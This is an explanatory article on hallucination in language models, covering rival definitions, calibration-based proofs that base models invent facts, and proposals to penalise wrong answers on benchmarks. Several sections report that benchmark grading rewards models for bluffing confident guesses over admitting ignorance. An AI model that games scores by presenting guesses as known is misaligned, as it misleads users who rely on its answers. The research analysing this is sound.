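# Hallucination in language models: error, or a sample of possible worlds?

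## What counts as hallucination

In research on language models, a hallucination is generated text that is plausible but false, or that the model's source material does not support. Examples include invented court cases in legal filings, wrong dates of birth, and summaries that add details missing from the original article. In May 2026 *The New York Times* corrected a story in which an AI tool had turned a summary of a Canadian politician's views into a direct quotation. The software developer Simon Willison has collected this and many similar cases on a blog.

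Many researchers regard hallucination as a defect to measure and remove. Others hold that a generative model exists to sample ways things might be, which philosophers call possible worlds, and that only some of these samples match the actual world. The disagreement is partly about language models and partly about the word "hallucination", which has at least four meanings in current use.

### How a language model produces text

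A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the question, any instructions, any attached documents), the model computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a stop marker comes up. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the response. The probability of the whole response is then a product, which Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, give as

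p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Chance enters when the software picks the token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draws spread. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives October a probability of 0.5, May 0.3 and March 0.2. October then comes up 50% of the time at temperature 1, about 66% at 0.5 and about 42% at 2.

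The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it assigns high probability to the text in a very large collection. The result is a base model, which continues any document in a likely way. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

No step in this loop retrieves a fact unless developers add a search tool that puts documents into the prompt. The steps are the same for Einstein's birthday, which the training text repeats many times, and for a stranger's, which it may never mention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They caution against blaming the token-by-token procedure itself, since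 people also speak one word at a time. Their mathematical account of errors applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text.

### From translation to chatbots

The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means a perception without a stimulus. In computing, it first had a positive sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to computer vision, where "hallucinating" meant filling in plausible detail, for example to sharpen a low-resolution image or complete a missing part of one.

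"Hallucination" came to mean an error when researchers applied the word to text. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers used it in 2019 for output that was detached from the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then gave it a definition that human annotators could apply. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any span of it lacked support in the input document. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document did not count as hallucinations.

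They tested the definition on 500 BBC articles, using one-sentence summaries from four systems and the sentence the BBC's own journalists had written for each article. Three annotators checked every summary. Between 73 and 79 per cent of the machine summaries contained at least one word that all three marked as hallucinated, as did 77 per cent of the journalists' sentences. The journalists' sentences were marked because they introduced the articles and often included true facts that the rest of the text did not repeat. Annotators with access to web search then judged whether the machines' hallucinated summaries were true, and more than 90 per cent of the additions from outside the document were wrong. Only this separate check for truth distinguished the journalists' background knowledge from a system's inventions, such as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", because the definition gave people and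 machines nearly the same score.

Two distinctions from this period have lasted. The first is between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the source article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved. A summary that puts the approval in 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, contains an extrinsic hallucination, though the added claim may be true. The second distinction is between faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, and factuality, which is agreement with the actual world, and a response can have either without the other.

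This scheme is hard to apply to chatbots, because most questions to a chatbot come with no source document. Some researchers compared answers with facts about the world instead, so hallucination came to mean factual error. Others compared answers with the training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, redefined extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the training data. "Extrinsic" now has two senses. When a chatbot correctly answers a question about Einstein's birthday, the answer is extrinsic in the older sense, because the prompt does not contain it, but it is not a hallucination in the newer sense.

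Usage has not settled since. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Mike Caulfield, a writer on digital literacy whom Willison quotes, argued in September 2025 that the term used to describe the strange behaviour of making up claims with no basis in any source, but became nearly worthless once people applied it to every mistake.

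### Four definitions

Most uses of the word fit one of four definitions.

Under the falsehood definition, a hallucination is a plausible but false claim, regardless of where the claim came from. Kalai and colleagues use this definition, and they count a long response as a hallucination if it contains even one falsehood.

Under the prompt definition, which comes from summarisation, a hallucination is content that the prompt does not support. Agnimo and colleagues, who use a test set labelled this way, note that even a correct statement counts if the supplied documents do not support it. Ji and colleagues accept the odd consequence that a model hallucinates when it exactly reproduces a real person's e-mail address from its training text, because the address was not in the input.

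On the training-data definition, a hallucination is content that neither the training data nor the prompt supports. Bang and colleagues defend a version of this definition and distinguish hallucination sharply from factual error. Suppose a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the most recent Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is false because it is out of date, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matches what the model learned. They draw this distinction because retraining or search fixes an outdated answer, while a model that would invent an answer may need to decline instead. A drawback of the definition is that outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so their tests use Wikipedia as a stand-in, along with questions about things that do not exist.

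Under the request definition, a hallucination is content that doesn't fit what the user asked for. Authors seldom state this definition in full, but they rely on it whenever they make an exception for fiction, as Kalai and colleagues do. It can also broaden the term. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), counts failures to follow instructions as hallucinations. In one of its examples, a user asks for an Arabic translation of a sentence on plastic pollution, and the model replies in English that plastic is commonly found in the ocean. The survey classes this reply as a hallucination even though it is true.

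### One birthday, four definitions

Ruth Pargeter, an invented example, is a retired surveyor whose birthday is 9 October, and no text in the training data gives it. An answer about her birthday can be true or false, and it can be supported or unsupported by the prompt or the training data, which makes four cases. A date in a short story is a fifth case, because a story makes no claim about the actual world.

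| Answer | Falsehood definition | Prompt definition | Training-data definition | Request definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October, copied from a correct page in the prompt (true, supported) | No | No | No | No |
| 9 October, by luck (true, unsupported) | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the user asked for known answers alone |
| 3 July, invented (false, unsupported) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 November, copied from a mistaken page in the prompt (false, supported) | Yes | No | No | Depends on whether the user asked about the page or the person |
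| 3 July, as a character's birthday in a story the user requested | Only if read as a claim about the actual world | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the correct copy and the invented wrong date get the same verdict in every column.

The falsehood and training-data definitions diverge more when questions have fewer possible answers, because lucky guesses are more common. Suppose a model with no information guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers, with each of 365 days equally likely. About three answers will be right, so the falsehood definition yields about 997 hallucinations and the training-data definition 1,000. If the questions are yes-or-no instead, about half the guesses will be right, and the counts become about 500 and 1,000, although the model produced all the answers in the same way.

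Language models also produce claims that are true but unsupported. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had computer science students rate claims in generated encyclopaedia articles for truth and for support in the original article. For a model trained with added noise to protect privacy, the better articles averaged 0.43 on truth and 0.32 on support, so some of the claims that the students judged true seem to have had no support in the original article. We can't tell from the ratings whether the model got these claims right by luck or had learned them elsewhere.

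A well-known case resembles that of the copied date. In December 2024 Google's search page displayed an AI summary announcing a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with a plot and a release date. No such film existed, and the summary drew on a fan-fiction site. Willison called it a hallucination, but some readers objected that the model had summarised the pages the search system supplied, as it was meant to. Willison granted that this was not a classic case but still applied the word to the system as a whole, because Google's page had displayed a false statement about the world. Both sides have a point, since the readers judged the model against its prompt, while Willison judged the product against the question a parent had typed.

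If the mistaken page was in the training data instead, and the prompt held only the question, the answer would count as a hallucination under the prompt definition. It still wouldn't under the training-data definition, since Bang and colleagues exclude any content that some part of the training data supports. That seems too lenient if the word is supposed to track reliability, because a model trained on enough popular errors could repeat them without ever hallucinating.

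The story date shows the opposite problem. Both definitions based on support count it as hallucination, along with nearly every sentence of fiction a model writes. Maynez and colleagues accepted this for their own definition, observing that open-ended writing "requires the model to hallucinate text", whereas a summary must stay with its source. Alansari and Luqman try to separate the two by calling creativity deliberate and goal-driven, and hallucination unintended by the designer or user. They also concede a grey zone, because people sometimes value hallucinated output when they are looking for ideas. Sampling works the same way whether the user wanted a story or a fact, so the difference has to lie in the request.

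Liu and colleagues propose to settle such disputes by requiring every definition to specify a reference world, the source of truth for the task, which may be a document, a database, the state of a web page, or the actual world. In their example, a model is told that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asked where he lives. It answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the prompt, but correct if it is the actual world. Formally, a response contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world, given a stated rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Claims whose truth is unknown do not count as hallucinations.

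This definition explains much of the confusion, and it handles the story date well, since the story can serve as its own reference world. It does not cover the other definitions as fully as the title suggests. An extrinsic addition to a summary is a claim that the source leaves open, so it should be classed as unknown and not count as a hallucination, unless we stipulate that the source is complete and anything it omits is false. The lucky answer of 9 October is true in the actual world, so a definition based on false claims does not cover it either. Any objection to that answer must concern how the model arrived at the date or how the answer presented it.

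The only feature the table leaves out is how the answer is presented. A model could have replied that Pargeter's birthday is "sometime in autumn", or that it might be 3 July but this is uncertain. Under the labelling rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a vague wrong answer is incorrect but not normally a hallucination, while a false name, date or number is a hallucination. Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as an incorrect answer given without any sign of doubt, because such an answer gives the reader no cue to check it. Their labelling procedure does not quite follow that reasoning. They ask the model each question in many phrasings, and if no phrasing yields the right answer but one yields "I don't know", they label the question as expressed uncertainty. Yet a user who saw only an unqualified "3 July" would have had no cue to check it.

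Some authors prefer other names, such as "confabulation", "bullshit" and "guess", which imply different views of where the fault lies. The choice of name depends on a question that no definition can settle by itself. When a model generates a plausible claim that nothing supports, does it fail as soon as it produces the claim, only if the claim is false, or only if the answer presents the claim as known?

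## The view that hallucination is a defect

People who regard hallucination as a defect treat a false claim as an error with causes that developers can identify and reduce. The most developed version of this view comes from researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model that predicts text well will invent some share of its facts, even if its training text contains no mistakes. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues generalised the proof and argued that hallucination also persists after post-training because the usual tests of language models reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment on four leading models.

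### Good prediction and false statements

A language model can be good at predicting text and still generate false statements. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should rate "sandwich" highly after "tuna", along with "salad". But if a model writes such a sentence from scratch, it is almost certainly false, because most combinations of person, restaurant, dish and day never happened. Pretraining rewards only prediction, so a base model that has learned how people write about meals will generate plausible but false reports of them.

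Calibration links good prediction to invention. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gave a 30 per cent chance. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to generated text. They call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear in ordinary text about that often, on average. This is a modest requirement, since a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day also meets it.

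### From generating to classifying

The 2025 proof converts a question about generating text into one about classifying it. It divides the plausible strings a model might produce into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors, where |V| and |E| are the number of strings in each. For hallucination, an error is a string containing at least one plausible falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text is a sample from a probability distribution p over valid strings only. Training produces a base model p̂, which assigns its own probability to each string. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to strings in E.

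Kalai and colleagues then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Toss a fair coin. On heads, draw a string from p, which will be valid. On tails, pick one of the strings in E, each with equal chance. The task is to label the string as valid or as an error. Any language model can do this: label the string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of wrong labels. The theorem is

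err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ compares the model with the training distribution. If A is the set of strings above the threshold, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the difference between the total probabilities that the two distributions give to A.

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong label separately. In the first, the classifier accepts an error as valid. That string comes up in the classification task with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, the threshold for acceptance. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

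Rejected valid strings need another step, because a valid string adds nothing to err. Suppose valid strings below the threshold make up a share b of the training distribution. They add b/2 to err_iiv. The share of the model's own output that falls below the threshold must be within δ of b. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, since there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − |V|/|E| − δ, must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

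Ruth Pargeter's birthday shows how tight the bound can be. A model that has no information and never answers "I don't know" might spread its answers evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes err_iiv one half. No string lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73 per cent.

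### Why pretraining keeps δ small

It is easy to build a model that never errs, but such a model loses calibration, which δ measures. Suppose the training text answers 90 per cent of birthday questions and admits ignorance on the rest. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is 0.9. A model that only repeats its training examples also makes no errors, but it omits facts that would appear in fresh text from the same source. If false strings far outnumber the training examples, its δ is about equal to the share of fresh text that states those missing facts.

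Pretraining works against both. It minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over text x and is high when the model gives real text a low probability. If the model's probability for every string in A is multiplied by a factor s, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, the loss changes with s at the rate p̂(A) − p(A) at s = 1. The size of this rate is δ. If the model puts 60 per cent of its output on A and the training distribution puts 50 per cent there, lowering s slightly reduces the loss. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, no such improvement is possible at a minimum of the loss.

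This argument is convincing for the loss on the whole distribution p. But developers minimise the loss on a finite sample, and a model that memorises the sample can have a low training loss and a large δ. The evidence about real base models is somewhat indirect. OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4 show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and less so afterwards. But the curves come from a multiple-choice test, and Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem is about a different kind of calibration.

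### Arbitrary facts and the singleton rate

To calculate the bound, we need the classifier's error rate. Kalai and colleagues work this out for what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has a fixed set of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen at random, independently of the answers to other questions. In the training text, each question is followed by its answer with some probability and otherwise by "I don't know".

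If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model learned nothing that helps predict it, so we can treat the date as if it were picked at random after training. Suppose the model's classifier accepts 73 of the 365 dates, or one fifth. It will reject the true date with probability four fifths and accept a random false date with probability one fifth. The coin toss gives the two cases equal weight, so the classifier's expected error is one half, however many dates it accepts. The theorem doubles this error, which gives a lower bound on err roughly equal to the share of answered questions that concern people missing from the training text.

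Statisticians call this share the missing mass. The classical method for estimating it goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent, because a butterfly picked at random from the net can stand in for the next catch. Its species is new to the rest of the net exactly when it is the only one of its kind, which is true of 200 in 1,000.

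The corresponding count for training text is the singleton rate, sr: the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact rate. The Arbitrary Facts theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

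For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates for each person, and a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0), the term 2/|E| subtracts 0.55 percentage points from the singleton rate. With 100 million training examples, the term in N subtracts another 1.46, which leaves a floor of about 18 per cent. With one million, the term in N grows to 11.79 points and the floor drops to about 8 per cent. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the floor is negative, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

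A model trained on less text does not invent less. The term in N allows for an unlucky sample, and Kalai and colleagues rounded it up by a wide margin to get a simple formula. With the tighter terms from their proof, the lower bound at one million examples is about 15.5 per cent.

The minimum error rate for a calibrated model also has an upper bound. In the birthday example, a simple algorithm can memorise every birthday in the training text. For people whose birthdays aren't there, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks a date at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 20.1 per cent. The minimum therefore lies between 18 and 20.1 per cent. Adding honest admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model can match how often people say "I don't know" without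 saying it more often when it lacks the answer.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, which can be very different from the share of people who are singletons. If one million examples mention 200,000 people once each and 20,000 famous people 40 times each, the singleton rate is 20 per cent, although 91 per cent of the people are singletons. The memorising algorithm answers correctly for every singleton and errs only on people whose birthdays it never saw, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model gets the singletons wrong. Singletons matter because their number indicates how many people's birthdays are missing from the training data.

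### How far the premises hold

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text repeats many misconceptions, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise error rates. That seems likely, since a model fitted to the text will also learn its common mistakes, though the theorem does not prove it. The assumption also excludes the popular errors on which the falsehood and training-data definitions disagree, so any falsehood the model generates is a hallucination under both.

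A more serious restriction is that the facts must have no pattern. Birthdays come close, but nationalities do not, because a surname gives some clue and lets a model guess a stranger's nationality much better than chance. The floor does not apply unchanged to such facts. It also does not cover questions with few possible answers. For a true-or-false question, |E| is 1, so the term 2/|E| alone subtracts 200 percentage points from the floor. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

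The earlier result depends on a similar condition, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity. Roughly, it means that no unseen statement is far more likely than the average one. *Innovation* (2026) splits this condition into two assumptions, one about which unseen statements are true and one about how probable they are. Without the second assumption, the error term grows with the size of the training text, and the bound no longer rules anything out once the text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

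Facts that follow from rules, such as sums, are at the other extreme. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong, so such mistakes must have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's errors to a poor model, because the software splits the word into tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. They also list other causes, including errors copied from the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems that no computer can solve efficiently, such as decrypting a message without the key.

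Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, and they are the most awkward case for the singleton-rate explanation. Kalai and Vempala reasoned that a publication usually appears in many places, including its author's web page and other people's bibliographies, so the singleton rate should be low and a base model should have no statistical reason to invent titles. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem sets only a minimum hallucination rate, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This reply is consistent with the theorem, but it means that the singleton rate doesn't explain invented references. The same may be true of invented court cases, since lawyers cite real ones repeatedly.

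The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, for instance a date as day and month. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when there are several ways. In practice, anyone measuring a singleton rate would have to recognise that an obituary and a party invitation give the same birthday, even if they word it differently. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can turn a fact that appeared twice into a singleton.

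Finally, the theorem assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and again expect worse results in practice. But the effect could go either way, since users who ask mainly about celebrities would see fewer errors than the floor predicts, and users who ask about their neighbours would see more.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

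*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) infers from the theory that simple counts of the training data could be enough to estimate how often a well-calibrated model hallucinates. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. The facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed two actors, a film, its director, its genre and its year. For each model, they drew 10,000 examples from distributions that ranged from heavy repetition to almost none. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The slope of one half fits the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration,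 which also rose. But the exact relationship varied a good deal with the type of model and the data, so they use the bound as a qualitative guide. A count of singletons therefore probably could not predict the hallucination rate of a commercial model.

Next they fine-tuned four small transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Models trained on text with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned faster.

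The theorem also implies that a model can hallucinate less if it is worse calibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by training the smallest T5 model normally for two thirds of the run, then repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by about 40 per cent. The repetition made the model overconfident about facts it had seen, so it generated doubtful ones less often. However, its error rate on direct questions levelled off, whereas ordinary training would have kept lowering it slowly.

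In GPT-2, repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by only 8 to 10 per cent, and repeating them late increased it. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40 per cent figure is probably a poor guide to how repetition would affect them. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

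None of this has to hold for a finished assistant, because post-training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, and they attribute its persistence in assistants to the way developers test these models.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an answer with any chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Guessing the birthdays of 1,000 strangers would earn about three points, while saying "I don't know" each time would earn none. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam, except that students also learn outside exams that bluffing has bad consequences.

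Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. In the 2026 version of the argument, Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent of the questions correctly, answered 76.8 per cent wrongly and abstained on 2.6 per cent. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly, answered 20.8 per cent wrongly and abstained on 63.2 per cent. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2.

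To find out how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR, which test knowledge and reasoning, mostly by multiple choice
- Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH, which consist of mathematics problems
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas
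- SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from dozens of fields

The tenth, WildBench, has another language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer.

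Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but developers publish their results on most of them. A greater weakness is that several of the ten have little to do with facts about the world. A failed software repair is an error, but few people would call it a hallucination, and it is not obvious that practice at repairing software teaches a model to invent birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores influence the choice of data, designs and algorithms throughout development. They prove that guessing maximises the score, but they don't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from this pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers can resist this pressure.

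Rewards during post-training can have the same effect more directly. *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, points out that a reward for correctness alone is the same for a hesitant error as for a confident one. In its measurements, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average, mostly because the model was overconfident, and many wrong answers had confidence above 0.8.

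### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored rather than adding more hallucination tests, which leaderboards could ignore. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. Abstaining always scores 0, so the penalty makes it worthwhile to follow the instruction. The table gives expected scores for an answer.

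| Chance that the answer is right | t = 0, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2; the *Nature* version has the correct value, 3. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point is two thirds, so a model with 70 per cent confidence would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, despite the instruction to answer only above 75 per cent.

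Exams for people, including India's engineering entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties for years. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that the instructions state the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher may depend on a number that neither was given. If it is stated, the best policy at every threshold t is to answer when the chance of being right is above t and abstain when it is below. They call this behavioural calibration. The 2025 paper's definition reverses the inequality, so that, as written, the model would abstain when its chance of being right is above the target.

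A model that followed the policy perfectly would still hallucinate under the falsehood definition. At t = 0.75, it should answer a question on which it is 80 per cent sure, and one in five such answers will be false. The policy limits how often a model guesses, but someone must still decide how much error is acceptable. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the use. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Users also rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. *I-CALM* (2026) explores one way around this, which is to state the payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt, without changing the model.

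A confidence target can only work if the model's behaviour depends on something like confidence, and there is some evidence that it does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other factor examined, although nobody had given the model a threshold.

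### Tests of changed scoring

The experiment in the *Nature* version tests whether a new scoring rule would favour a model that hallucinates less. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA, with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table gives average scores per question, without the check and then with it.

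| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Score with penalty 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score with penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

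The check cut GPT-5's share of wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from about 28 to 9 per cent (the first column of scores minus the second). With the check, every model scored higher when each error lost a point but lower on ordinary accuracy, so a developer who wanted to climb a leaderboard would leave it out.

The improvement in accuracy when the rule is stated is weaker evidence than it looks. With no penalty, the model is told never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gain there comes from a second attempt, not from abstaining.

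Even without the check, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold went up, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. When the instructions instead told GPT-5-mini to guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2 to 1.5 per cent, its errors rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent, and its accuracy rose above o4-mini's.

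These results support the claim about incentives, which is that the choice of scoring rule determines whether a method that reduces hallucination looks like an improvement. But an experiment on four existing models can't show whether companies would release more reliable models if leaderboards changed.

Other researchers have put the penalty into training. A fixed penalty is the simplest option, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that it trains the model for only one confidence threshold. The paper proposes a method that trains a model to follow whatever confidence target it is given. In tests on several benchmarks and model sizes, the method largely preserved the models' general abilities, and its calibration was competitive with that of other methods.

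*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers all thresholds in another way. The model gives an answer and a confidence p, and the software withholds the answer if p is below the user's threshold. Averaging the reward evenly over all thresholds gives v − (p − v)², where v is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model reports p = q, where it equals q². A model therefore gains by being right more often and by reporting its chances accurately. A random guess at Pargeter's birthday with a stated confidence of 1/365 has an expected reward of almost zero, while the same guess with a stated confidence of 90 per cent has an expected reward of about −0.8.

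Penalties can also make a model too cautious. *CalibraRL* examines questions that a model answered in some attempts and abstained from in others. It takes high accuracy in the answers as a sign that the model didn't need to abstain. Its reward for "I don't know" therefore depends on how well the model does when it answers the same question.

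## The view that generated content is a sample of possible worlds

Kalai and Vempala expect that even an ideal, superintelligent model would hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy. Other writers accept that good prediction leads to false statements but do not regard those statements as errors. In their view, a base model that is working properly generates ways in which a text, and the situation it describes, might continue, and only some of these match the actual world.

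### A tree of continuations

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe language models as multiverse generators. They used GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020. If a program runs such a model twice on the same prompt, the continuations diverge as soon as sampling picks different tokens. The program can keep both, continue each in several ways, and repeat, which produces a tree with the prompt at its root. Every path through the tree is a different story. Branching three ways at ten successive points gives 59,049 paths. Reynolds and McDonell compare the tree to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in its own branch.

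The paths differ for two reasons. Suppose the prompt is a sentence in which Ruth Pargeter locks her office and walks to her car. The sentence leaves open whether somebody is waiting in the car, so a passenger may greet her in one continuation while the car is empty in another. These continuations differ about the present because the prompt doesn't fully describe it. Reynolds and McDonell call this interpretational multiplicity. Even if the prompt described the present completely, the future would still be open, because the car might or might not start. They call this dynamic multiplicity.

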